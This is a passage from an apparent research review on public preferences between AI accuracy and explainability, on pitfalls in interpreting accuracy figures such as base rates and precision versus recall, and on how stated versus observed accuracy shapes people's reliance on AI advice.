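The researchers also varied the stakes and whether the AI was allocating something scarce. The flu could be mild or deadly, for example, and the vaccine plentiful or in short supply. When 84 people rated explainability on its own, it mattered more when the stakes were high (by 0.85 points on the five-point scale) and when the resource was scarce (by 0.49). On the slider, both conditions pushed people towards accuracy. High stakes seem to make people want both qualities more, and accuracy slightly more than explanation when they can't have both.

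These shifts on the slider were small compared with how much the answers varied. High stakes moved the average by 0.12 standard deviations when each participant saw all the versions of a scenario and by 0.06 when each saw only one, while scarcity moved it by 0.09 and 0.03. But the overall preference for accuracy was small too, so the shifts make up much of it. The reported effects imply that people had little or no preference for accuracy over explanation when stakes were low and resources plentiful, with an average close to 0 in the first study and about −0.1 in the second.

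### What two citizens' juries decided

Two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry, had five days to consider the question, whereas someone moving a slider may not have thought about it for long. A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people, chosen to resemble the wider population, who hear expert witnesses on a policy question, discuss it and vote. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports how the 18 jurors in each city voted in February 2019.

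The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants and making decisions about offenders. For each use, they chose between three systems. One explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert, one explained them partially and was as accurate as the expert, and one was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation. The table combines the votes of both juries.

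| Scenario | Full explanation, below expert accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, above expert accuracy | Jurors who called an explanation at least fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

In the two medical scenarios, 86% and 92% of jurors chose the most accurate system. They argued that accurate diagnosis saves lives and that better matching wastes fewer kidneys. One group saw little need to explain a kidney match to the recipient, comparing it to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". Jurors also thought stroke patients had little need for an explanation, since doctors don't usually give one now.

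Jurors saw recruitment differently because they doubted that there was always one best person for a job, which makes it unclear what an accurate decision would be. An explanation could also help rejected applicants do better next time. In the criminal justice scenario, some jurors doubted that AI could judge who would reoffend, and many wanted offenders to know what they needed to change. Jurors also worried that the data in both scenarios contained past bias, which is a good reason to discount an accuracy figure. If a recruitment system learns from biased hiring decisions and its developers test it against more of them, it may score highly only because it repeats the bias.

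The size of the stakes cannot explain these votes. A wrong decision about an offender can be very serious, yet only eight of the 36 jurors chose the most accurate system for that case. Accuracy seems to have mattered most to jurors when they thought there was a right answer and when an explanation would not help the person do anything differently.

The comparison between scenarios is not entirely fair, because their witnesses differed. Those in the medical scenarios included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, who could speak for the people affected. In the other two, the witnesses were recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would be using the systems. The juries were also small enough for results to vary by city. In the recruitment scenario, Manchester's jurors split equally between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the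 middle one.

### When a success rate is enough

In these studies people said which system they wanted, but not whether they wanted to see its accuracy figure. Some discussions in Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020), *A cold, technical decision-maker*, come closer to answering that question. The researchers held five three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the UK and the US, using scenarios modelled partly on the juries'. Participants again compared three systems, the most accurate of which was right 95% of the time.

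Some participants accepted an accuracy figure in place of an explanation. One German participant said that if a system worked well in 19 out of 20 cases, "I don't necessarily need to know how exactly it works". Similarly, a patient may choose a surgeon by success rate without understanding the operation.

For others, the same figure made an explanation more important, because they knew that some decisions would be wrong but not whether theirs was. They imagined being in the remaining 5% and wanted reasons so that they could spot a mistake and challenge it. One said, "It only sucks if you are the five percent," and compared it to poker, where even the best hand can lose.

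High accuracy can be a disadvantage to someone who wants to contest a decision. One US participant preferred a system that was right only 75% of the time because they thought people would trust it less and would not use it as evidence. A few others thought a decision would be harder to overturn if the system was known to be very accurate.

Woodruff and colleagues found that the severity of the consequences sometimes affected what people wanted but was often not the main consideration. Preferences also depended on whether the decision was mechanical or called for judgement, whether the person would get another chance, and whether they could act on an explanation. They varied with the person's role too. Participants in the UK agreed that a company hiring staff would want accuracy, while an applicant would want an explanation.

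The researchers do not report how participants voted, because the voting procedure varied between workshops. We therefore know that some people considered a success rate sufficient, but not how many.

### Choosing between 75%, 85% and 95%

A more recent experiment used actual percentages and a larger sample. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer, 2025), 468 online participants imagined choosing an AI system for an organisation. They could pick a fully transparent system that was 75% accurate, a partly transparent one that was 85% accurate, or one that was 95% accurate but gave no insight into its decisions. Each participant chose for one use: predicting the risk of an eye disease, screening job applicants, scoring loan applicants, or selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme.

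Participants split about evenly among the three systems, so about a third accepted five times as many errors in return for full transparency. As in the juries, people favoured accuracy more in medicine, where the odds of choosing a more accurate system were 1.9 times as high as in hiring or credit scoring and 1.7 times as high as in criminal justice. According to the study's statistical model, about 43% chose the 95%-accurate system in medicine and about 29% in hiring.

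That is far below the juries' 86% and 92%. The jurors had heard days of evidence, and their medical scenarios involved an emergency and an organ transplant, whereas an eye-disease forecast may have seemed less urgent. The online participants were also choosing on behalf of an organisation, and may have thought about having to manage the system as well as about the patient. Because the studies differ in all these ways, it's impossible to tell which difference mattered. Even in medicine, we can't assume that people will strongly prefer accuracy.

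Hunsicker and colleagues also tested the wording of the figure. Half the participants read accuracy rates, such as 95%, and half read error rates, such as 5%. The researchers expected people to choose a more accurate system when they read about errors, but found no clear difference. Every percentage came with an equivalent count out of 100 cases, which may have made it easier to see that the two versions meant the same thing.

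The wording did change how people felt about the system they had chosen. Those who read accuracy rates instead of error rates rated their trust 0.18 points higher on a five-point scale, and the system's competence 0.17 points higher. A company could therefore gain a little trust by advertising "95% right" instead of "5% wrong", without improving the product.

### When little is at stake

All these examples involve fairly important decisions. Most people encounter AI more often in search suggestions, online shops and other tools where a mistake does them little harm. The IBM designers thought that performance information mattered least in such cases. But users may not want any kind of explanation there, in which case we could not infer anything specific about accuracy figures from the low rank of performance.

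Evidence from everyday use suggests that people seldom want explanations of any kind when little is at stake. In Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), *Are Explanations Always Important?*, 14 people kept a diary for two weeks about the low-stakes intelligent systems they used. They wanted an explanation in only 7% of entries. In separate interviews, 21 people tended to feel that looking at an explanation would not be worth the effort.

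People sound much keener on explanations when researchers ask them for a rating. In *Quantifying the Demand for Explainability*, Weber, Hußmann and Eiband (2021) surveyed 212 mostly young people about software including search engines, online shops and navigation. Demand for explanations averaged 3.6 out of 5 for AI systems already in everyday use and 4.3 for systems not yet widely available, such as self-driving cars and personalised medicine. The higher figure could reflect higher stakes, but these systems were also less familiar.

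The diary's 7% and the survey's 3.6 don't necessarily conflict, because rating an explanation as important takes less effort than reading one. The diary is probably the better guide to what people would look at, although it is small and predates modern chatbots by a decade.

Neither study separates accuracy figures from other explanations. Nussberger and colleagues' slider does so to some extent, because people used it to trade accuracy against explainability at different stakes. If low stakes reduced the desire for both equally, the balance should not have moved, but it moved towards explainability. This gives the designers' view some support, but the shift was tiny and concerned how accurate people wanted the system to be, not whether they wanted to see an accuracy figure.

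More direct evidence is scarce. The questions people asked in *Information That Matters* varied with the risk they saw, but the products differed too, which may explain the variation. In an experiment on stated accuracy, using a cash bonus to set the stakes had no detectable effect. A better test would give people the same system for a trivial and a serious purpose, and record how many looked up its accuracy and how many looked up other information.

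Until someone runs that test, one reason to treat explanations and accuracy figures differently is the effort that put off Bunt and colleagues' participants. Users must make that effort for every result that comes with an explanation, but they need to read an overall accuracy figure only once.

### Wanting accuracy without asking for the figure

The designers' ranking is compatible with the preference for accuracy, because people can want an accurate system without wanting to see a metric. Passengers want a safe aircraft, but few ask the airline for its failure rates. In the slider studies and the juries, people could choose accuracy as a quality of the system, whereas the IBM designers ranked questions that a product might answer for its users.

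This distinction follows from what each study measured. The reason people would want accuracy but not ask about it is less certain. They may assume that someone else has checked. Patients already rely on doctors to choose and interpret tests, and some Vancouver participants looked to government approval or a company's reputation.

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 3,000 US adults to test whether such checks matter to people. Respondents imagined visiting a clinic where an AI system, much like the skin app, would diagnose a rash from a photograph. They repeatedly chose between two visits that differed at random in the AI's performance, its training data, who had approved it and whether a clinician was present. This design, called a conjoint survey, shows how much each feature changes people's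 choices on average.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Increase in the chance of choosing it, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | Worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
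| Representative training data | No information about the data | 11.9 |
| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration | No approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known medical centre | No certification | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | 7.8 |

People valued having someone else check the system, but they responded more to a large difference in performance. They also mentioned performance most often when explaining their first choice. The survey described performance by comparison with doctors, which may be easier to use than a percentage. It gave everyone this information, so it shows that people use performance information when they have it, but doesn't show whether they would look for it.

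In another conjoint survey, dermatology patients gave explainability more weight in their choices than diagnostic accuracy (26.6% versus 20.6%), according to the review *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026). The gap was wider among patients who had used AI before (29.5% versus 16.0%). These weights depend on the options a survey offers. Patients choosing between two systems of nearly equal accuracy will give accuracy little weight, even if they would never accept an inaccurate system. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that patients always put accuracy first.

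If people skip accuracy figures because they expect someone else to check, they should care less about performance when a clinician is present or a regulator has approved the system. Bracic and colleagues report the average effect of each feature across all the others, so we can't tell from those averages whether oversight makes up for weaker performance. The idea is plausible but remains an inference.

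## Why is an accuracy figure hard to interpret?

An accuracy figure can lead people who want an accurate system to choose one that doesn't serve them best. Suppose a clinic wants to screen 1,000 people for a disease that 50 of them have, and can choose between two AI systems. System A labels everyone healthy. System B correctly flags 45 of the 50 ill people, but also wrongly flags 95 healthy ones.

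| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people found | 0 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Healthy people flagged | 0 of 950 | 95 of 950 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| Recall | 0% | 90% |
| Precision | None, as it raises no alarms | 32% |

System A tells all 1,000 people that they are healthy, so it is right about the 950 who are, and its accuracy is 95%. System B is right about 45 of the 50 ill people and 855 of the healthy ones, which gives it an accuracy of 90%. A clinic that went by accuracy would choose System A, even though it misses all 50 ill people.

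A useless system can have high accuracy when one answer is much more common than the other, because it can always give the common answer. Half the images in the skin app's test showed cancer, so an app that always answered "harmless" would have been 50% accurate. If one in a hundred of the marks people photograph at home were cancer, the same app would be 99% accurate on those photos.

### Which mistakes people can live with

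An accuracy figure gives every mistake the same weight. For example, System A might make 50 mistakes, all missed illnesses, while System B makes 100, of which five are missed illnesses and 95 are false alarms. Choosing System B means 45 fewer missed illnesses but 95 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if missing an illness is more than about 2.1 times (95 / 45) as bad as a false alarm. Most people would probably put that ratio far higher for a serious disease with a cheap follow-up test.

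Nobody can make this judgement from the accuracy figure alone. A third system could have the same 90% accuracy as System B while missing all 50 ill people and flagging 50 healthy ones.

Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015), in *How Good is 85%?*, measured how people weigh the two kinds of error. They described imaginary products to 50 people, who rated how acceptable they would find the accuracy of 16 versions of each. Precision and recall ranged from 50% to 100%, and the survey expressed them as counts. For example, one version of an electricity monitor recognised the clothes dryer 8 of the 10 times someone used it, and twice reported the dryer when another appliance was running. Another 22 people rated imaginary versions of a weather forecast they already used.

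The researchers used the ratings to estimate how much weight people gave to precision relative to recall. A weight of 0.5 means people valued both equally, and a lower weight means they valued recall more.

| Product | Weight on precision |
|---|---|
| Burglar alarm that texts the owner | 0.36 |
| Rain forecast | 0.46 |
| Electricity monitor | 0.49 |
| App for locating colleagues | 0.49 |
| Burglar alarm that calls the police | 0.53 |

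People clearly gave more weight to recall when the alarm sent a text. A false alarm only makes the owner glance at the phone, while a missed intruder could do much more harm. When the same alarm called the police, false alarms were a greater burden and the preference for recall disappeared. The other weights were too close to 0.5 to show a clear preference, although 88% of the people asked about forecasts thought unexpected rain was worse than forecast rain that never came.

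The two alarms could run on the same software and be equally accurate, yet people would judge them differently, so the question in the study's title has no general answer. Kay and colleagues give the example of a sensor that identifies which appliances are running. A few false reports would hardly matter to someone trying to find which appliance adds most to the electricity bill, but they could start arguments if a parent used the sensor to check how much television a child watches.

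People may also be stricter about accuracy in hypothetical cases than in practice. Participants rated the forecasts they used as more acceptable than imaginary ones with the same accuracy, and were less sensitive to differences in accuracy between the real ones. The evidence is only suggestive, because there were just 22 participants and most found their existing forecasts acceptable.

The researchers left true negatives out when they modelled these ratings because they doubted that it matters much to a homeowner that the alarm correctly stays silent when nobody is breaking in. System A's 95% consists entirely of true negatives. In medicine, a correct "healthy" result can be valuable because it reassures people, but System A would have reassured them whether or not they were ill.

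### What the average leaves out about one person

A person flagged as ill by System B might, like the skin app's user, mistake the 90% for the chance that their result is right. That chance is 32%, because only 45 of the 140 people the system flags are ill.

People can make the same mistake with recall. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, describe a well-known example from breast cancer screening. If 1% of women have cancer, and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers (its recall) and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of women who test positive once have cancer. Patients and even doctors often answer 80% instead. Psychologists call this base rate neglect because it ignores how rare the disease is.

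The chance that an alarm is right can change a great deal while accuracy stays the same. System B correctly classifies 90% of ill people and 90% of healthy people, so it is 90% accurate however common the disease is. If half the people screened were ill, 90% of its alarms would be right. With 5% ill, as in the example, 32% are right, and with 1% ill, only about 8% would be. Someone who knows the accuracy but not how common the disease is cannot tell how likely an alarm is to be right.

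Even these calculations are valid only if the system works as well on new people as on those in the test, and it may not. Von Felten and colleagues describe a screening tool that learns from data collected during an outbreak of dengue fever, a tropical disease that resembles flu at first. After the outbreak, the tool may still diagnose dengue too often and miss more common illnesses. If its developers had also tested it on outbreak data, the problem would not have shown up in its accuracy figure.

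The researchers tested a version of this with 46 lay users, who judged whether fictitious patients had a cold, flu or dengue. They trained one model on balanced data and another on data with too many dengue cases. Participants were worse at telling when to follow the second model. The data were artificial, but the experiment suggests that a mismatch between training data and real use can affect people's decisions as well as the system's answers.

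A system can also be much more accurate on some kinds of case than on others. For an experiment on how people use AI advice, *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) tested a crowd-counting model on four sets of photographs. Its accuracy at picking the larger of two crowds ranged from 72% to 93% across the sets. An average over all four would have overstated the model's accuracy for some users and understated it for others, depending on which photographs they had.

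Breaking the figure down by type of case helps, but each resulting figure is still an average. Someone with an unusual case may need an estimate for that case alone. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with reasoning puzzles in which some participants saw the AI's predicted probabilities. These participants recovered from 37.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 16.2% for participants who saw explanations from a language model. They also agreed with fewer of its right answers (75.8% versus 84.2%). Overall, the experiment found no statistical evidence that seeing probabilities led to more correct answers than seeing the AI's prediction alone.

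### Better than whom?

Whether 75% accuracy is good depends on how well the user would do without the system. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) used that figure for an AI system that advised people on loan applications. In a pilot that included several hard cases, 20 people working alone made the right decision only 43% of the time. Most people would therefore have done better by following the system.

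In the main experiment, 281 people each judged ten applications, first alone and then with the system's advice. One group saw only the advice. Another was also told that the system was 75% accurate, and a third got the figure with an analogy. The analogies compared the system's reliability to that of a five-day weather forecast or the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine, or to the punctuality of French trains.

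Neither the figure nor the analogies clearly changed how often people followed the system's advice. Participants made the right final decision 54% of the time with advice alone, 55% with the figure and 48% with an analogy. The system was right in seven of the ten cases, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 70%.

Some people did find the analogies helpful. On a five-point scale, participants rated the weather analogy 3.74 for usefulness, the vaccine analogy 3.34 and the train analogy only 2.42. Several said they knew nothing about French trains. Those who were familiar with their analogy also felt they understood the system better, though the researchers did not test whether they did. Of the 57 people who commented negatively, 14 said the percentage was already clear enough.

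An analogy can also bring in opinions that have nothing to do with the AI. One participant distrusted weather forecasts and therefore distrusted the system. Another thought French trains were very punctual, so being told the trains were 75% reliable made no sense to them.

He and colleagues ran a second study to check whether the choice of analogy had affected the results. This time, 248 people saw all three analogies. They were much more familiar with weather forecasts and the vaccine than with French trains, but relied on the system about as much with each analogy.

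He and colleagues suspect that participants understood the 75% figure well enough but overestimated their own ability. This would explain why a clearer figure made no difference, but it is a guess, because the study did not ask participants how well they thought they were doing. The analogies did not compare the system's accuracy with the participants' own. Knowing that the system is as reliable as a weather forecast does not help someone who wrongly believes they would be right 80% of the time.

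### From a percentage to a decision

Someone who knows how the system compares with a person must still decide what to do with its answer. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) makes this point about medicine, where measures such as recall do not capture the consequences of using a model. It recommends also using decision curve analysis, which compares using a model with treating everyone and with treating no one.

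In the screening example, System A amounts to sending no one for a follow-up test. Sending everyone would find all 50 ill people but would also mean testing all 950 healthy people. Compared with System B, that is five more cases found and 855 more healthy people tested, which would be worth doing only if a missed illness were more than 171 times as bad as an unnecessary test (855 / 5). System B is therefore the best of the three options if a missed illness is between about 2 and 171 times as bad. Below that range the clinic should test no one, and above it the clinic should test everyone.

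The usual way to put this into a single number is net benefit. It is the number of cases found minus the number of false alarms, with each false alarm counted as a fraction of a case because it matters less. If one missed illness is as bad as ten false alarms, System B scores 45 − 95/10 = 35.5 per 1,000 people, System A scores 0, and testing everyone scores 50 − 950/10 = −45.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a review of 32 performance measures, calls accuracy "improper" at any medically relevant decision threshold other than 0.5 or the proportion of people who have the disease. A doctor who would act on a 10% chance of disease, for example, is using a threshold of 0.1. An improper measure can give a better score to a model whose probabilities are wrong than to one whose probabilities are right. The review recommends net benefit and three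 other ways of reporting performance, most of them graphs for specialists. These may help a clinic choose a system, but few patients could read them without help.

### Redrawing the numbers

A table of right and wrong results like the skin app's, which researchers call a confusion matrix, shows much of what an accuracy figure leaves out, but lay people struggle to read it. For *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) interviewed seven people and surveyed 102 others about such tables, using real results from an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

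The terms confused almost everyone, including 98% of those surveyed. One interviewee knew that a "positive" result from a doctor might be bad news, but could not tell whether the word here meant "high risk" or "reoffended". About half also had trouble with the direction of the table, such as whether a number counted high-risk defendants who did not reoffend or the reverse.

The researchers then gave 483 people one of five versions of the same information and asked them 11 questions. People given the standard table answered 6.65 correctly on average. Replacing its technical terms with plain labels such as "labeled high risk" and "didn't re-offend" raised the average to about 8.2, and a flow chart with plain labels raised it to about 8.9. A bar chart and a tree diagram were not clearly better overall than the table with plain labels, although the bar chart helped with the hardest questions.

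People also found the table easier to understand with plain labels, rating it 5.1 out of 7 on average, up from 2.9. They didn't find the flow chart any easier than the plainly labelled table, even though they answered more questions correctly with the chart. Some comments suggested that people were less used to the flow chart. A company that asks customers which design is easiest might therefore not choose the one they understand best.

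Plain labels helped people most with finding a number in the table. They made no clear difference to a set of questions that included working out percentages, such as the percentage of people labelled high risk who did not reoffend. Someone flagged by System B needs to answer this kind of question, so it might be better to do the arithmetic for them and say that "45 of the 140 people flagged were ill".

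Percentages can be useful when people have two systems to compare and know what the numbers mean. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, asked 196 people to imagine buying an AI system that reads handwritten digits. One system had 99% "test" accuracy and 80% "validation" accuracy, and the other had 95% and 90%. The researchers explained the difference between the two measures. They seem to have used "test" for performance on the training data, since they warn that a very high score may mean the system has memorized its examples.

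Participants preferred the second system, which did better on new data. On a six-point scale where lower ratings were better, they gave it an average of 2.37 and the first system 2.95, a fairly large difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Their preference was sensible, but an advertisement that gave only the 99% and 95% figures could have led them to prefer the first system.

However, this result does not prove that they understood the explanation, because the second system also had the higher average of the two figures (92.5% versus 89.5%), and anyone who just averaged them would have preferred it too. Participants only rated the systems and were not asked to use them. About half also saw pictures of where a system was certain or uncertain, but they were no more satisfied with the explanation than those who saw only numbers.

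### Does being good at maths help?

People with more mathematical skill may be better at using information about a system. Suresh and colleagues gave 22 questions about maths, logic and machine learning to 175 adults, ranging from beginners to people who knew a lot about machine learning. Participants then judged which of two crowds was larger or identified similar-looking animals, sometimes with a model's advice. In some rounds they were allowed or required to watch short videos about the model, its training data, its accuracy on that type of image and its prediction for the case.

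The accuracy figures in the videos ranged from 72% to 93%, but people did not follow the model's advice more when the figure was higher. People who had watched the accuracy video followed the advice more often, including much of the advice that was wrong. The video seems to have made the model more convincing whatever the figure. However, watching was voluntary in some rounds, so people already inclined to follow the advice may have been more likely to watch.

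Among participants with a moderate knowledge of machine learning, those with better maths and logic scores made fewer mistakes after wrong advice when they had to watch all the videos. This difference did not appear when they saw only the advice. Among people with similar maths scores, those with a moderate knowledge of machine learning did not clearly do better than those with a low one. Mathematical skill may help people use the information in such videos, but the videos covered four topics, so we can't tell whether it helped with the accuracy figure in particular.

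In the loan experiment, He and colleagues found no clear link between numeracy and reliance. But they asked people to rate their own numeracy, whereas Suresh and colleagues tested it. The tasks also differed, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Fewer than 28% of participants correctly answered a question about false positives and false negatives, one of the hardest in the test, although more than 80% had at least a bachelor's degree. It would be unrealistic to expect most users to work out from a technical table how often System B's alarms are wrong.

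### What a clearer screen could and could not fix

System B's display could replace the 90% with this text: "Out of 1,000 people tested, 50 were ill. The system found 45 and missed 5. It also raised false alarms for 95 healthy people." This avoids the technical terms that confused Shen and colleagues' participants, and shows which mistakes the system makes. If anyone has measured how doctors did with the same people, the display could add those results.

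Strictly speaking, this replaces the accuracy figure instead of explaining it. The accuracy calculation adds the five missed cases to the 95 false alarms, and a user given only the total can't separate them again, even with an analogy or chart. Better presentation can help with unfamiliar words, awkward tables and arithmetic, and with margins of error, which confused many of the Vancouver participants. But a developer must publish more than one number to show which errors occur or how a person would compare.

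Some difficulties would remain even if the screen showed all the counts. A person flagged by System B would know that about a third of such alarms are right, but not whether theirs is one of them. The counts would also be a poor guide if the disease were rarer where they live than among the people the system was tested on. And they would still have to decide how much worse it is to miss an illness than to have an unnecessary follow-up test, which depends on the disease, the follow-up test and what matters to them.

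## Does a stated accuracy figure still count once people have seen the system work?

A stated accuracy figure still influences people after they have seen a system's results, but less than before. If the results are poor, the figure may have no detectable influence. In the experiment that compared stated accuracy with observed results most directly, a record of only 20 cases affected people far more than the figure in the instructions. Twenty cases are too few to measure accuracy well, so people may sometimes give too much weight to what they have seen.

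Much of the evidence comes from three experiments in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019). The paper is about people who use a system without knowing how it works. They can judge it by its stated accuracy, the few results they have seen and what they know about the subject, and these may conflict.

### Guessing who wants a second date

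The participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They predicted the outcomes of 40 real speed dates from an earlier study. The people on those dates had recorded whether they wanted to see each other again, so the researchers knew the right answers.

For each date, participants read about one of the two people, including their age, what they valued in a partner and how they had rated their date on qualities such as intelligence and fun. Participants guessed whether this person would want a second date, then saw a machine-learning model's yes-or-no prediction and could change their guess.

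After judging 20 dates, participants saw a feedback screen with their own score and the model's score on those 20, but they never learned whether a particular guess or prediction was right. They then judged another 20 dates.

The first experiment had 1,994 participants. Some read nothing about the model's accuracy beforehand. The others read that it had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large data set, and saw a reminder of this figure with every prediction.

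All four stated accuracy figures were true. The researchers had built four models, measured their accuracy on 500 people held back from training, and selected 40 dates for which all four gave the same predictions. Every participant therefore saw the same dates and predictions, and the feedback screen always gave the model's score as 80%. If one group followed the model more than another, the difference had to come from the stated figure or chance.

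Before the feedback, people who had read an accuracy figure of 90% or 95% followed the model more often than the rest. Those who had read 60% or 70% behaved much like those who had read no figure. The size of the figure mattered here, unlike in the experiment by Suresh and colleagues, though only the step from 70% to 90% made a clear difference.

Yin and colleagues report the size of this effect as η² (eta squared), the share of the variation between participants that one factor accounts for. Before the feedback, η² for the switch fraction was 0.061, so the stated accuracy figure accounted for about 6% of the variation in how readily people changed their answers to the model's.

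After the feedback, the stated figure still had a statistically clear effect on switching, but it accounted for only 1.4% of the variation (η² = 0.014), less than a quarter of its earlier share. People who had read a figure of 70% no longer differed detectably from those who had read 90% or 95%. Most of the remaining differences were between the 60% groups and the groups with the two highest figures.

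Participants' ratings of their own trust followed the same pattern, with η² falling from 0.049 before the feedback to 0.008 after it. They gave both ratings at the end of the session, so they had to rate their earlier trust from memory.

The researchers also varied participants' pay. Everyone earned $1.50, and about half could earn another 10 cents for each correct final answer, up to $4 in all. The bonus had no detectable effect on how often people followed the model, before or after the feedback. This suggests the main results were not due to people being too bored to think about the figure. But we can't infer from stakes of a few dollars how people would behave if their health were at risk, and Yin and colleagues warn that higher stakes might have an effect.

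### When the results are much better or worse than the figure

A score of 80% was fairly close to most of the stated figures. In the second experiment, with 757 new participants, the model scored either 55% or 100% on the first 20 dates, and the stated figure was either 60% or 90%. Before participants learned the model's score, those who had read 90% again followed it more than those who had read 60%, whichever set of predictions they saw. This difference persisted among people who then learned that the model had scored 100%, but was no longer detectable among those who learned that it had scored 55%.

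This experiment could not isolate the effect of the observed score, because the 55% and 100% versions used different dates. The third experiment therefore gave all 1,042 participants the same 40 dates. On the first 20, the model was right 55%, 80% or 100% of the time, depending on the group. On the last 20, everyone saw the same predictions, and 80% of them were right. Any difference in how people treated those last predictions had to come from what they had read or seen earlier.

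People who had seen a better score from the model switched to its answer more often in the second half, whether the instructions had given its accuracy as 50% or 90%. So even a very low stated figure did not stop people from responding to good results.

The stated figure also mattered in the third experiment, even for people who had seen the model score 55%. This seems to contradict the second experiment, where the stated figure made no detectable difference after a score of 55%. Yin and colleagues suspect the results differed because the second experiment compared people who had read 60% with people who had read 90%, while the third compared 50% with 90%. A bigger gap should produce a bigger effect, which is easier to detect with a given number of people.

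The extra ten points may not fully explain the difference. People who read 50% had in effect learned that the model was worthless, since a coin toss would do as well on a yes-or-no question. The poor model's accuracy also improved to 80% after the feedback in the third experiment, whereas in the second it stayed at 55%. Participants received no further scores, but they may have found the better predictions more plausible and so been more willing to believe the original 90%.

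### Stated accuracy, observed accuracy and confidence together

A later experiment with the same task helps to choose between these explanations. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) recruited 1,224 people and gave each prediction a confidence score. Their eight groups covered every combination of the model's stated accuracy (60% or 90%), its actual accuracy on the first 20 dates (55% or 95%), and its confidence level (low, with scores of 0.5 to 0.8, or high, with scores of 0.8 to 1).

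Before the feedback, participants whose model was right only 55% of the time did not know how poor its predictions were. In these groups, stating an accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised the switch fraction by 5.5 percentage points. This effect was small (0.17 standard deviations), and the data were compatible with anything from almost no effect to about twice that size. In the groups with the better model, the effect was 0.30 standard deviations. People therefore still paid attention to the overall figure when they also had a score for each prediction.

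High confidence scores made people think the predictions were more likely to be right, by 7.2 percentage points in the groups with the poorer model. But the scores did not reliably make people follow the model more often or say they trusted it more.

After the feedback, every prediction came with the stated accuracy, the observed accuracy and the confidence score. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each of these affected people in the second half. An asterisk marks effects too small to distinguish from zero.

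| Comparison | Belief that the predictions were right | Switching to the model's answer | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed accuracy: 95% rather than 55% | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Stated accuracy: 90% rather than 60% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10* |
| Confidence: high rather than low | 0.56 | 0.04* | 0.02* |

Observed accuracy had about four times as much effect on switching as stated accuracy. It accounted for 12.6% of the variation in switching, compared with 0.9% for stated accuracy (η², from Rechkemmer and Yin's supplementary material).

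The comparison somewhat favors the observed score. The two observed scores were 40 points apart, while the two stated figures were only 30 points apart. Participants had also learned the observed score more recently, and had first seen it next to their own score. These differences may have exaggerated the gap but seem unlikely to account for all of it.

A higher stated accuracy figure made people follow the model more only if they had seen it do well. This matches the second experiment by Yin and colleagues, in which the stated figure no longer had an effect once people had seen the model score 55%.

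It also makes it less likely that better predictions in the second half were enough to restore the stated figure's effect in the third experiment. Rechkemmer and Yin gave everyone the same predictions in the second half, 80% of them right, yet the stated figure did not regain its effect on people who had seen a score of 55%. The 50% figure seems a more likely reason for the different result, but this isn't certain. Rechkemmer and Yin also repeated the observed score beside every later prediction, which may have drawn attention away from the stated figure.

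### Why confidence scores changed beliefs but not behaviour

It seems odd that people would think a prediction more likely to be right without being more willing to follow it. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only the model's estimate. They also point out that participants gave their beliefs on the same 0-to-1 scale as the confidence score. Someone who has just read "0.9" may type a high number without thinking much about whether the prediction is right.

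They also suggest that people change their answer only when their belief that the model is right passes some threshold. If someone's threshold is 70%, a high confidence score that raises their belief from 55% to 62% will change the belief they report but not their answer.

The experiment's design may also matter, because each participant saw either only low scores or only high ones. This tested whether people follow a model more if it is always confident, but it was poorly suited to testing whether they use the scores to decide which predictions to follow. In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, where each person saw both high and low scores, people agreed with the model more often when its confidence was high.

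### Comparing the system with oneself

In the first experiment by Yin and colleagues, people followed the model more after the feedback, even when its 80% score was lower than the stated figure. The share of final answers that matched the model's and the switch fraction both rose in all ten groups, although the increase in the switch fraction could have been due to chance in three of the groups that had read 90% or 95%.

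This is surprising, because anyone who had read the 95% figure had reason to be disappointed. Yin and colleagues also cite earlier research on "algorithm aversion", in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it did better than human forecasters. But in the speed-dating task, people saw the model's total score next to their own, without seeing any particular mistake. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants (3.4%) did at least as well as the model on the first 20 dates.

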